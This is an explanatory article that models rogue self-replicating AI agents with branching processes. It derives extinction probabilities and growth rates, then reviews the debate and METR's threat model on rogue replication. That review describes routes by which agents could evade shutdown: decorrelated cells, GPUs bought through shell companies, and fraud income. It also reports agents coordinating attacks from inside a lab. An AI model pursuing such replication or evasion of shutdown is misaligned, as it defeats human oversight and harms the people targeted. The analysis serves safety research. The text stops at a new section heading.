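# Can a population of AI copies persist when most copies fail? Branching-process models of replicating AI agents

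## What it means for a population of AI copies to survive

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses software tools to run commands, browse the web, write code and pay for services. Some agents can also set up more working agents like themselves on other computers. AI safety researchers worry about rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves and acquire resources outside anyone's control. Agents are unreliable, but a population of them could survive even if nine in ten copies break down, provided the rest make enough new copies.

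A population of AI agents can grow even if nearly every agent in it fails, so the likely failure of any one agent doesn't imply that the population will die out. Suppose nine agents in ten fail before copying themselves, and the tenth makes twelve copies before it stops too. The average is 1.2 copies per agent, so a hundred agents leave about 120 successors.

A branching process models a population in which each member leaves a random number of successors, and each successor does the same. The model gives the population's average growth rate and the chance that it dies out.

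Branching-process models grew out of a question about surnames. Victorians worried that aristocratic family names were disappearing, and in 1873 the statistician Francis Galton posed a problem in the *Educational Times*. He asked what share of surnames would vanish after a given number of generations if fixed percentages of men had no sons who reached adulthood, one son, two sons, and so on up to five. The Reverend Henry William Watson sent in an answer, and the two published a joint paper in 1874. (The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had worked on the same problem in 1845, apparently without their knowledge.) Later writers applied the model to mutant genes and to neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. When the model is applied to AI agents, a man corresponds to an agent, his sons to its working copies, and the surname to the line of descent. Copies of an agent's files on idle disks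 don't count, just as daughters didn't count in Galton's problem.

### Units, copies and lineages

Almost every number in the argument depends on what counts as a unit of the population. A unit is one active AI system that can help to bring further such systems into operation. This wording follows Crawley and Tanaka's *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper from Harvard University and NTT Research, which counts active systems rather than machines, processes or calls to a model. Copying a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), obtaining computing power, or moving or restarting a system adds to the population only if it results in one more active system that can contribute to later attempts. So an agent that copies its weights to forty servers and gets a working agent running on two of them has added two units.

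Counting processes that can't help make copies as units can make a dying population seem to be growing. Suppose half of the twelve "copies" in the opening example start but can do nothing towards making another. The true average is then 0.6, and the population will die out. A unit need not succeed at copying, though. The nine failures in the example were all units, since each could have helped to make others if it had lasted.

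Crawley and Tanaka point to three precedents for this way of counting units. Models of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one operator's command, distinguish a compromised machine from one that has connected to the network. Some tests of AI replication check whether the new system can itself repeat the replication task. Engineers who build agent systems already separate the controller from the place where it executes tasks and from the logs it leaves. By the same reasoning, a controller that directs several subagents adds only one unit to the population if all of them work together as a single system.

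A model that completes most of the steps of copying itself and then stalls has added no units. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described tests on 12 October 2026 that examined whether models could find vulnerable internet-connected devices, copy themselves there and keep spreading. Small models managed many of the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed.

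A copy is a unit that another unit started. A founder is a unit present at the start, whether a person launched it deliberately or it escaped someone's control. A founder's lineage consists of its copies, their copies, and so on. A copy belongs to the lineage even if it runs a different model from its parent. Crawley and Tanaka also allow a population to recruit AI systems that are already running. A recruit adds one to the population just as a copy does, although no unit started it.

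A fatal failure is any event that ends a unit for good. The unit may wreck itself through its own error, run out of money or computing power, or be found and shut down. Most of what people call agent failure is not fatal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that could pay for their own operation, cites a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time. This does not imply a death rate of 97.5%, because an agent that fails at a job, or at copying itself, can try again as long as something keeps it running. Non-fatal failures become fatal when they use up the resources the unit needs to keep running.

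### Three ways of making a copy

What a unit lives on depends on how it came into being, and there are at least three ways to make one.

Many writers use self-replication in the strict sense to mean that an agent moves its own model's weights to a new machine and starts the model there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as deploying a complete, functional replica on other machines without human supervision, which takes the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) adds that the replica must have the same functionality as the original and that the system must work out the plan itself. For the most capable commercial models, the weights are the hard part to copy, because their developers keep them private and some have begun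 to put safeguards around them. The files are also large. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters (the learned numbers) takes up about a terabyte. Uploading that would take roughly nine days at the 10 megabits a second the essay assumes for a slow home connection, but under a quarter of an hour on a link a thousand times faster, so the safeguards probably matter more than the size.

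Once it is running, such a copy needs continuous access to machines with enough memory and processing power to run the model. It must rent them, steal time on them or persuade somebody to provide them. But it does not depend on a model provider, so no company can stop it by refusing to answer its requests.

An agent can also install an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so it doesn't have to steal weights. It gains access to a suitable machine, downloads the model, adds the software that turns it into an agent and starts it. Running the copy costs about as much as running stolen weights of the same size, and no provider can cut it off. The copy can be exact if the parent runs on an open-weight model, but a parent that runs on a private model will have offspring with a different and perhaps weaker one. The 2025 replication paper treats installing an open model as a lesser subtask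 and defines replication as producing a copy that matches the original. When counting a population, though, installing an open model may be enough if the new system can help start others.

The lightest method of replication copies only a few small text files and no model weights. Many agents consist of a general framework, text files that contain the agent's instructions and memory, and a connection to a model hosted by a company. *Personality Self-Replicators* examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework of this kind, in which the files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. The essay describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her agent to make a copy of itself on a hosting service. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a virtual server, downloads the framework, copies its personality files across and starts a second agent with the same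 instructions.

A copy like this needs very little hardware and can run on free hosting for a while, but it cannot act without calling a model. The host can close the server, the model provider can refuse the requests, and a payment firm can cut off the funds. The essay notes that an agent may get round a refusal by switching to another provider or model, though it judges that only the most sophisticated models could function as long-running agents at the time. It expects shutdown to range from simple to very difficult, with the hardest case being an agent that runs on an open model and rents its machines through a network with no central operator. Such an agent, though made of text files, is close to an installed open-weight model in its independence and its running costs.

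All three kinds of copy have some costs. Qu and colleagues list running or calling the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. They cite one developer's report that its model runs for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, which is $168 a week if it runs continuously. They also cite a user's claim that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. These figures come from different systems, and the earnings claim comes from a LinkedIn post, so the $32 difference isn't evidence that any agent has broken even. It does show how thin the margin could be. A copy whose earnings don't cover its costs dies when its starting money runs out, unless it finds free or stolen resources.

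### Four questions that run together

Discussions of replicating AI tend to conflate four questions: whether one unit survives, whether a lineage survives, whether the population grows, and whether it does harm. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, defines autonomous replication as the ability to make copies, spread and adapt without human help, then moves within a few sentences to global spread, resistance to shutdown and the permanent loss of human control. It also claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once replication is reliable. Shutting down a server still ends the unit on it, though, and whether the lineage survives depends on how many servers are shut down and how quickly the remaining units replace them. Branching processes can help answer the questions about lineage survival and population growth, but they are of little use for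 the other two.

A unit's survival depends mostly on engineering and money. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to cover its costs but remains tied to one host or one account. If that instance is shut down, the agent stops, whatever its balance. Replication makes every machine disposable, so the lineage can persist even if individual units last only hours. The lineage of a sturdy unit that never copies itself still ends when that unit does.

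A lineage survives as long as at least one of its units does. A population can grow on average even when most of its lineages die out. In the opening example, nine founders in ten fail without making a single copy, so at least nine lineages in ten end immediately, even though the population as a whole tends to grow. A single escaped agent of this type will therefore most likely leave nothing behind, but among a thousand of them, at least one probably will leave surviving copies.

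A lineage with no units left is extinct even if its files remain on a disk. Extinction in this sense need not be permanent, because a person can start those files again and so supply a new founder. *Personality Self-Replicators* recounts a similar return by the malware Emotet, which was spreading again within a year after police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021.

Growth is a rise in the total number of units across all lineages, which can happen even if copying cannot sustain the population. Crawley and Tanaka stress that adding an agent does not by itself make a population self-sustaining, since additions must outpace losses. The source of the additions also matters. OpenClaw's use was growing very quickly in early 2026 because people kept installing it. Each such installation is a founder, and the number of running agents could rise for years through new founders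 alone, even if the average unit made far less than one working copy. Such a population would shrink once people stopped launching new agents. To tell whether copying can sustain a population, we need to know which units were started by other units and how many working copies each unit made before it ended.

AI agents can do harm without forming a lineage that can survive unsupervised. In the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI used a message board inside the company's own infrastructure to share what they had learned about vulnerabilities and to coordinate attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sourbut (2026), who uses that attack as his running example in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but he classes full escape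 as still hypothetical. A lasting lineage also need not do great damage. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power from agents made of text files, and compares them to computer viruses, which cost a good deal but do not threaten civilisation. It describes copies of a model's own weights as far more dangerous, because a model able to steal its weights and run them elsewhere would have to be very capable. That danger depends on the ability of each copy, which a count of copies does not measure.

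## When a population outlives its members: the mathematics

In answering Galton's problem, Watson wrongly concluded that every surname must eventually die out, however many sons men have on average. The probability of extinction is a solution to an equation that always has 1 as a solution, and Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, trace Watson's mistake to that solution. If a population grows on average, the equation also has a smaller solution, which is the correct probability. J. F. Steffensen published a proof in the 1930s without knowing of Galton and Watson's work, and others rediscovered the result several times during the Second World War.

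### The extinction equation

Take one founder and sort its lineage into generations. The founder is generation 0, its copies are generation 1, their copies are generation 2, and so on. Write p₀ for the chance that a unit makes no working copies before it ends, p₁ for the chance that it makes exactly one, p₂ for two, and so on. These chances add up to 1, and together they are the offspring distribution. The reproduction number R is the average number of copies:

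R = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

In the opening example, which we'll call the all-or-nothing case, nine agents in ten make no copies and the tenth makes twelve. So p₀ is 0.9, p₁₂ is 0.1, the other probabilities are zero, and R is 1.2. The offspring distribution describes how many copies a unit makes over its whole life, so failed attempts don't appear in it unless they end the unit. An agent that fails nineteen times, succeeds on the twentieth attempt and then stops has made one copy.

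If every unit has the same offspring distribution, with a mean of R copies, then one founder produces on average R units in the first generation, R² in the second, and R^t in generation t. The extinction probability q is the chance that the founder's lineage eventually has no units left.

To find q, consider what the founder does. With chance p₀ it makes no copies, and its lineage ends with it. With chance p₁ it makes one copy. That copy is now in the position the founder was in, so its own lineage dies out with chance q. With chance p₂ the founder makes two copies, and both of their lineages have to die out, which happens with chance q² if the two are independent. *Extinction in a branching process* (2012) uses the same reasoning to reach the equation

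q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The right-hand side is a function that mathematicians call the generating function of the offspring distribution:

f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

So q must be a solution of f(s) = s. The generating function f encodes the whole distribution. Its curve starts at f(0) = p₀ and reaches f(1) = 1, because the probabilities add up to 1, and its slope at s = 1 is R.

Since f(1) = 1 whatever the distribution, s = 1 is always a solution. To see which solution is the real extinction probability, follow the lineage one generation at a time. Let q_t be the chance that the lineage has died out by generation t. At the start q₀ = 0, because the founder is running. The argument that gave the equation for q also gives a rule for getting from each generation to the next:

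q_(t+1) = f(q_t)

Xia (2025) illustrates this calculation in *The Branching Process*, a review for biologists, using invented figures for an invasive hornet. Half of the queens leave no daughter queens, 30% leave one and 20% leave two, so R is 0.7. Applying f repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.808 and 0.873, which are the chances that a queen's line has ended after one, two, three and four generations.

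The numbers in such a sequence never fall, because f rises as s rises. They also can't pass any solution r of f(s) = s. Since 0 is at most r, f(0) is at most f(r), which equals r, and applying f repeatedly shows the same for each later number. The sequence therefore climbs towards the smallest solution between 0 and 1, which is q. For the hornets the equation is 0.2q² − 0.7q + 0.5 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 2.5. The smallest is 1, so the hornets are certain to die out, and Xia calculates that this takes 2.4 generations on average.

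### Why the threshold is one copy per unit

The shape of the curve f explains why R = 1 is the dividing line. The coefficients of f are probabilities, so none is negative, and the slope of the curve never decreases as s goes from 0 to 1. The slope reaches its maximum, R, at s = 1. The solutions of f(s) = s are the values of s where the curve meets the diagonal, a line with slope 1 that, like the curve, passes through (1, 1).

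If R is at most 1, the curve drops more slowly than the diagonal, which has slope 1, as both run left from (1, 1). The curve therefore stays above the diagonal all the way to s = 0. The two meet only at s = 1, so q equals 1 and extinction is certain.

The one exception is when every unit always makes exactly one copy. Then f(s) = s, the curve lies on top of the diagonal, and the smallest solution is 0. The lineage lasts forever, with each unit handing over to the next. Textbooks exclude this case as trivial, and so does *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), a set of lecture notes. Such a lineage is also very fragile. If one handover in a thousand fails and no unit makes a spare copy, R is 0.999 and the lineage lasts about a thousand generations on average.

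If R is above 1, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at (1, 1), so just to the left of that point it lies below the diagonal. At s = 0 its height is p₀, which is at least 0, so there it lies on or above the diagonal. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal at some s below 1, and it does so only once because it keeps getting steeper. That value of s is q.

For R below 1, a quicker argument uses the fact that the chance that any unit is still running can't be larger than the average number still running. After a hundred generations, a hundred founders with R = 0.9 leave an average of 100 × 0.9^100 units, or about 0.003, so the chance that any unit is still running is at most 0.3%.

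When R = 1, the average number of units never changes, yet extinction is certain. The number of units rises and falls by chance, and once it reaches zero it stays there. The average stays level because the few lineages that last a long time become large. Corral and Font-Clos show that no finite size is stable when R > 1 either. In this model, a lineage either dies out, with probability q, or grows without limit, with probability 1 − q.

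### From one founder to many

If n founders' lineages are independent and each dies out with probability q, they all die out with probability q^n. As long as q is below 1, a population with enough founders is therefore likely to persist even if most copies fail.

In the all-or-nothing case the equation is q = 0.9 + 0.1q¹². Applying the rule generation by generation gives 0.9, 0.928, 0.941, 0.948 and so on, approaching 0.966. One founder's lineage therefore has about a 3.4% chance of surviving. The chance that the lineages of a hundred founders all die out is 0.966^100, or about 0.03, so the chance that at least one survives is about 97%.

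A unit that gets exactly two attempts at copying itself, each with a 0.6 chance of success, also makes 1.2 copies on average. Corral and Font-Clos solve this case for any chance of success p above one half and get an extinction probability of q = ((1 − p)/p)². For p = 0.6, q is (0.4/0.6)², or about 0.44, so one founder's lineage survives 56% of the time. Four such founders have about a 96% chance of leaving a surviving lineage, nearly the same as a hundred of the all-or-nothing kind.

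The same power rule applies to a lineage that has already grown. Once a single founder's lineage has 100 running units, its chance of extinction is the same as if it had started with 100 founders. In Xia's example with R = 1.1, a single individual's line dies out 82% of the time. If it reaches 100 individuals, the chance of extinction falls to about four in a billion. A supercritical lineage therefore faces almost all of its extinction risk early. In the all-or-nothing case, 93% of the lineages that die out do so when the founder stops without having made a copy.

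The exponent n counts the units that can reproduce independently. Xia points out that a bee colony with a thousand members and one reproducing queen has an extinction probability of q, not q^1000. The same is true of an AI controller with a thousand subagents if the subagents can't carry on without it, which is another reason to count such a system as one unit.

### Same average, different odds

The two cases with R = 1.2 differ only in how unevenly the copies are spread among units. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this unevenness. The table adds two standard distributions with the same R. A Poisson distribution describes the number of copies a unit makes when it has many independent chances to make one, each with a low probability. A geometric distribution is more uneven, with most units making few copies and some making many. It arises when a unit repeatedly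 either makes another copy or ends, with the same probabilities each time.

| Offspring distribution (R = 1.2 in every row) | Variance | One founder's lineage survives | At least one of ten lineages survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attempts, each with chance 0.6 | 0.48 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Poisson | 1.2 | 31% | 98% |
| Geometric | 2.64 | 17% | 84% |
| No copies (0.9) or twelve (0.1) | 12.96 | 3.4% | 29% |

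The average decides whether survival is possible at all, and the spread has a large influence on how likely it is. Corral and Font-Clos derive a formula that is accurate when R is only slightly above 1:

chance of survival ≈ 2(R − 1) / variance

Halving the margin above 1 or doubling the variance therefore halves the chance of survival. The formula gives 3.1% for the all-or-nothing case, close to the true 3.4%. It gives 83% for the two-attempt case, where the true figure is 56%, so it is inaccurate when survival is likely.

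The probability of survival also cannot exceed 1 − p₀, because a founder that makes no copies ends its lineage. A single founder's lineage can therefore be unlikely to survive even when R is above 1. If one unit in a hundred made 120 copies and the others made none, R would be 1.2, but a founder's lineage would survive only about 0.3% of the time.

Infectious diseases show the same effect. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, used contact-tracing data from eight diseases and found that the number of people each patient infects often varies widely. They concluded that a newly introduced disease dies out more often than one would predict from the average alone, but that the outbreaks that do take hold are more explosive. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted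 a branching process to the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries, and its results suggest that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of onward infections. With an R of 2.5 and the paper's central estimate of the unevenness, a single case would fail to start a lasting chain of infections about 86% of the time, compared with 11% if the number of people each case infects followed a Poisson distribution with the same R.

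Unevenness also makes the surviving lineages larger. After ten generations, the all-or-nothing case has an average of 1.2^10, or 6.2, units per founder. But about 96% of lineages have died out by then, and the other 4% have about 160 units each, so the average does not describe a typical lineage. An observer who looked only at the survivors would also greatly overestimate R, because they all had unusual luck at the start.

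### Adding time

Generations are awkward for AI agents, since one agent may copy itself within an hour while another takes a month. The linear birth-death process tracks the population over time instead of by generation. In any short stretch of h days, each unit makes a working copy with chance λh and ends with chance μh. The copying rate λ and the death rate μ are the same for every unit and never change.

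The copying rate λ counts only successful copies. An agent that tries to copy itself five times a day and fails nine times in ten has λ = 0.5 per day, as does an agent that tries once every two days and always succeeds.

A population of n units gains λn units a day on average and loses μn, so its average size grows or shrinks exponentially. Starting from n founders, the average size after t days is

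n·e^((λ − μ)t)

A unit runs for 1/μ days on average and makes λ copies a day while it runs, so it leaves an average of R = λ/μ successors. R is above 1 exactly when λ is above μ, and *Sensitivity analysis of a branching process evolving on a network* (2015) presents these as two equivalent tests for whether a population can survive. The growth rate per day is λ − μ, which R alone does not determine. If λ and μ are both ten times higher, R stays the same but the population doubles ten times as fast.

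If λ = 0.5 and μ = 1/3 per day, each unit on average runs for three days and makes a copy every two days, so R is 1.5. The average population grows at a rate of 1/6 per day and doubles in about 4.2 days.

To get the extinction probability, look at the next thing that happens to a founder. It is either a death, with chance μ/(λ + μ), or a copy, with chance λ/(λ + μ). After a copy there are two units. Because the rates never change, an old unit has the same prospects as a new one, so both lineages have to die out independently. That gives

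q = μ/(λ + μ) + (λ/(λ + μ))·q²

The extinction probability q is the smaller of the two solutions, 1 and μ/λ. For n founders, *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) gives an extinction probability of (μ/λ)^n when λ is above μ, and 1 otherwise. With the example rates, a single founder's lineage has a 2/3 chance of dying out. The chance that ten founders' lineages all die out is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%.

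These figures agree with the generation-based theory. Each event in the life of a unit with constant rates is either another copy or its end, with fixed odds, so the number of copies it makes follows a geometric distribution. Xia notes that q is 1/R for a geometric distribution with R above 1, so R = 1.5 gives q = 2/3. Epidemiologists, as in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, use the complement, 1 − 1/R, as the chance that one infected person starts a major epidemic.

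The birth-death process can also tell us when extinction happens. Let p(t) be the chance that one founder's lineage has died out by day t. Applying the same reasoning to the first short moment of the founder's life gives an equation for how fast p rises:

dp/dt = μ − (λ + μ)p + λp²

The first term covers the founder's own death, the last covers the case where it makes a copy and both lineages then have to end, and the middle term accounts for the chance that one of these events happens at all. The solution, which appears in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) among other places, is

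p(t) = μ(e^((λ − μ)t) − 1) / (λe^((λ − μ)t) − μ)

For n founders the chance is p(t)^n, by the same multiplication as before. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1/3, one founder's lineage has a 23% chance of dying out within a day, 44% within three days, 58% within a week and 64% within two weeks. The chance that it ever dies out is 67%, so about 87% of the lineages that die out do so within a week. A lineage that survives two weeks will probably keep growing unless the rates change.

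The size of a population that starts from one founder is hard to predict. After two weeks the average is 10.3 units, but 64% of lineages have died out by then, and the survivors average 29 units. *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes* gives the full distribution of sizes, which is geometric among the survivors. About half of the survivors have 20 units or fewer, and a few have well over a hundred. The standard deviation for one founder is 22 units, about twice the average. A hundred founders leave 1,031 units on average, with a standard deviation of 219, about a fifth of the average. The exponential growth curve therefore predicts the population's size fairly well when there are a hundred founders, but badly when there is a single escaped agent.

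### The cost of a set-up delay

So far a new copy could start copying itself at once. A real one would need time to get ready, for example to download a model, find more computing power or earn enough to pay for the next server. Suppose each new unit needs d days before it can begin, and can end at any time during those days at the usual rate μ. It gets through the set-up period with chance e^(−μd). After that it is in the same position as a unit without a delay, which makes λ/μ copies on average. So

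R = (λ/μ)·e^(−μd)

With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1/3 per day, R is 1.5 without a delay. A one-day delay lowers it to 1.07, and a two-day delay lowers it to 0.77, which makes extinction certain. R falls to 1 when the delay is ln(λ/μ)/μ, here about 1.2 days, and the population can persist only if the delay is shorter than that. This limit equals the average lifetime of a unit multiplied by the natural logarithm of the no-delay R. If the no-delay R were 3 and units still ran for three days on average, the limit would be 3.3 days.

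The fall from 1.5 to 1.07 hurts the population more than it may seem to. Putting the delay into the generating function and solving for q gives the chance that one founder's lineage survives:

1 − q = e^(−μd) − μ/λ

The chance that a single founder's lineage survives is 33% without a delay and 5% with a one-day delay. With ten founders, the chance that at least one lineage survives falls from 98% to 40%.

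Growth slows down too. Suppose the number of new units started per day grows at some rate g. The units making copies today are those that started at least d days ago and are still running, and since the population was smaller then, there are fewer of them than there would be without a delay. Adding up their copies gives an equation for g:

λ·e^(−(μ + g)d) = μ + g

With no delay, the growth rate is g = λ − μ. With a one-day delay and the example rates, g is about 0.018 per day, and the population doubles in 38 days instead of about four.

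Biologists have studied the same effect in species whose young take time to mature. *Adding a fecundity-survival trade-off to a discrete population model with maturation delay* (2025) presents models with a critical delay beyond which too few individuals reach maturity to sustain the species. When waiting brings some advantage in these models, the population can be largest at an intermediate delay. The same could hold for agents that use the set-up time to make themselves harder to remove or better funded. If a day of preparation cut the later death rate from one in three to one in five per day, R would be 1.79, compared with 1.5 for an agent that starts copying at once.

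### How long a doomed population can last

A population with R below 1 will die out, but it may take a long time. Suppose a population starts with 1,000 units, with λ = 0.45 and μ = 0.5 per day, so R is 0.9. Each unit runs for two days on average. If the units made no copies, the last one would stop after about 15 days on average. With copying, the population takes about 100 days to die out and makes about 9,000 copies.

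The hundred days come from a formula that Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013), in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, derived while studying the last stages of epidemics. When μ is above λ and the number of founders n is large, the time to extinction is approximately

(ln(n) + ln((μ − λ)/μ) + W) / (μ − λ)

Here W follows the standard Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many independent values and has an average of about 0.58. It appears because each founder's lineage lasts for a random time, and the population lasts as long as its longest-lived lineage. With the numbers above, the average time to extinction is 104 days, and half of populations die out by day 99 or 100. Nine in ten die out between roughly day 70 and day 150.

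A population's average survival time grows with the logarithm of the number of founders, so adding founders extends it relatively little. Starting with a million founders instead of a thousand would raise the average from 104 days to about 242. Narrowing the gap between the two rates has a much larger effect. If λ rises from 0.45 to 0.49, so that R is 0.98, a population with 1,000 founders typically lasts about eleven months.

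The last part of the decline is also the least regular. Brightwell and colleagues show that when R is close to 1, the population falls fairly smoothly until it has about 1/(1 − R) units left. It then wanders up and down at around that size or below, for a period of the order of 1/(μ − λ) days. In the example, that is about ten units and a few weeks. They tentatively compare this with the end of real epidemics of Ebola in Sierra Leone, smallpox and polio, where smooth decay curves also fitted badly. Someone monitoring AI agents who counted eleven units on day 90 and eleven again on day 100 couldn't tell from those counts whether R was a little below 1 or a little above it.

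A few months of survival don't prove that copying sustains a population, especially if it began with many founders. A population that can't sustain itself may still last long enough to cause trouble, or for somebody to improve the agents and push R above 1.

### What the formulas assume

These results are exact consequences of four assumptions, and each assumption does a particular job.

- Units fail and copy themselves independently of one another. This is what allows the chances to be multiplied in q^n, and also in the terms q², q³ and so on of the extinction equation. The average R^t doesn't need it within a generation, so a population could grow as fast as predicted on average while its chance of dying out was far higher than q^n. One event that ends many units at once breaks this assumption.

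- The rates are constant. A unit that has run for a month is no more or less likely to end today than one that started this morning, and conditions outside don't improve or get worse. The extinction equation itself needs less than this. It requires only that the offspring distribution stays the same from one generation to the next. The formulas in days need the full assumption, although they can be adapted if the changes follow a known course. *Multiscale Modelling of Birth-Death Processes* (2026) does this with an equation of the same kind as the one for p(t), in which λ and μ vary with time. Random changes in conditions are harder, because they affect all the units together.

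- All copies are identical to their parents in the respects that matter. One offspring distribution describes every unit, so a copy's lineage dies out with the same q as the founder's. If copies can be weaker or stronger than their parents, a single R no longer describes the population, and the calculation needs several types of unit.

- Resources never run out. However many units exist, the next one finds a server, an account or a customer as easily as the first did. *Heterogeneity matters*, a paper on epidemic models, notes that branching processes have no saturation built into them. This is a reasonable approximation while a population is small. It can't hold for ever, and even a little competition changes the long-run result. In *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (2012), a population whose units compete with one another eventually dies out with certainty,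 even if λ is above μ, although at low numbers it behaves almost like the process without competition.

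## The argument for persistence in writing on rogue replication

Writers on rogue replication argue in prose that agents loose on the internet would be hard to eradicate. They rarely calculate an extinction probability or state the assumptions behind the branching-process formulas, but those assumptions are implicit in their claims about money, hardware and the police.

### Separate cells or a visible target?

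The worry about rogue replication grew out of a 2023 proposal by the evaluation group now called METR to test models for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with obstacles without help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* lists similar frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside METR's.

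Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (ARA), treats ARA as a danger in its own right. If a GPU, the type of processor that runs large models, costs a dollar an hour and an agent can earn that much without interruption, he expects something like exponential growth. He thinks the population would probably level off later and become something like an endemic virus. Rebooting every cloud provider wouldn't remove it, because agents could hibernate on local computers and anybody could download the model and start it again. In his words, it "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". He gives a 60% chance of a gradual and irreversible loss of control if the agents could also adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown. He expects early versions to be dumb, and thinks people might manage to stop them.

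A hibernating agent that wakes up continues its lineage, whereas a model relaunched from downloadable weights starts a new one. Downloadable weights therefore allow new lineages to keep starting without making any one lineage last longer.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied under the post that he didn't find the threat compelling. He argued that rogue agents would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to find and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. Once they were spending large sums of money, they would have to fool the police as well. He added that ARA began as a benchmark, something easy to measure that roughly tracks other dangers, and that people had since started treating it as a threat.

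Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answered that rogue agents would have vast amounts of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation operating outside the law has had. Ngo replied that more labour would make them easier to detect and so easier to shut down. He granted that the agents' crimes might be hard to stop, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them paying for computing power.

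Hjalmar Wijk of METR disagreed about the computing power. He wrote that there are plenty of untracked GPUs, both gaming cards and data-centre chips, and that he could buy or rent them with minimal identity checks. Agents could recruit people to buy cards in shops, have orders delivered through intermediaries or set up fake AI start-ups. They could then house the machines with hosting firms that ask few questions, or in ordinary office buildings. Another commenter reported that the week before, they had rented three servers with eight data-centre GPUs each without any identity check.

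Wijk's argument about shutdown is the closest thing in the exchange to a branching-process argument. He found it quite plausible that the authorities would fail to shut down the operation if it ran as dozens or hundreds of separate "cells", each with enough labour to work out its own security. He compared the cells to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have survived very expensive attempts to eliminate them. His argument requires the cells to fail independently, and he says their security and operations must be "decorrelated".

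Ngo and Wijk can both be right about detection. A large operation does leave more traces than a small one, as Ngo says, but a trace helps investigators only against the cells they can connect to it. Their disagreement depends on whether finding one cell helps investigators find the next. If cells shared software or suppliers, or paid in the same cryptocurrency, that would support Ngo's view.

Wijk defended only the view that rogue AIs of about human level, in a world like that of 2024, might be difficult to shut down completely. He didn't claim that rogue agents could hold 5% of the world's GPUs, and he expected their access to hardware to get worse over time. He also didn't claim that fairly dumb agents causing a massive disaster by copying themselves should be a main concern. Ngo's strongest points are about whether such agents would matter, and a population can persist for years without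 mattering much.

Greenblatt and Wijk also estimated what hardware a large model would need. Wijk's hasty estimate spread a ten-terabyte model over twenty servers with eight GPUs each, linked by an ordinary data-centre network. That cluster might produce 15,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. If a busy agent used 50 tokens a second, one cluster would serve about 300 agents, all of which would stop if someone shut it down. For models of this size, n, the number of founders in the formula q^n, should therefore be closer to the number of clusters than to the number of agents.

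### METR's threat model

In November 2024 METR published a fuller version of the argument, by Josh Clymer, Wijk and Beth Barnes. It begins with a developer losing control of a capable model's weights, for instance because the developer releases them or somebody steals them.

Rogue agents then need an income. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes give the example of business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or executive and persuade a company to send them money. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

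The agents would next have to turn their money into hardware. They are not legal persons, which could make it harder for them to rent or buy GPUs, but the authors think that shell companies would get them past basic identity checks. Agents could also buy gaming cards, which are several times as numerous as data-centre GPUs. More hardware runs more agents, which can earn more money. To avoid shutdown, the agents could spread themselves over a decentralised network of clusters, and the authors judge that competent agents could probably hide most of these.

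If such an income were $200 million a year and GPUs rented for $2 an hour, it would pay for about 11,000 GPUs running continuously. That is about 70 clusters of the size in Wijk's forum estimate, or around 20,000 agents at 300 per cluster. Seventy clusters is within Wijk's "dozens or hundreds" of cells, so the operations in the two arguments are about the same size.

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no "decisive barriers" to rogue agents reaching a large scale. This is weaker than predicting that they would, since a series of obstacles can stop most attempts even if none is decisive alone. The three also disagreed about whether minimally capable agents, those only just able to carry out the steps, would reach a large scale. METR decided to give this threshold a lower priority in its own work.

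In this threat model, survival depends partly on the population as a whole, because the network can outlive the loss of a cluster. To end it, the authorities would have to find enough of the clusters. METR gives no reproduction number (R), death rate or extinction probability. Growth to a large scale requires R to stay above 1 for a long time, so a reader can infer that METR thinks this is possible. But METR doesn't argue that the population would survive even if most copies failed.

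Other writers use the language of populations more openly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, defines rogue replication as one agent or a small set of them producing a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task. The definition also requires the agents to secure computing power and evade shutdown. It gives no test for when a population sustains itself, which R would provide.

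### Cheap copies and hosted models

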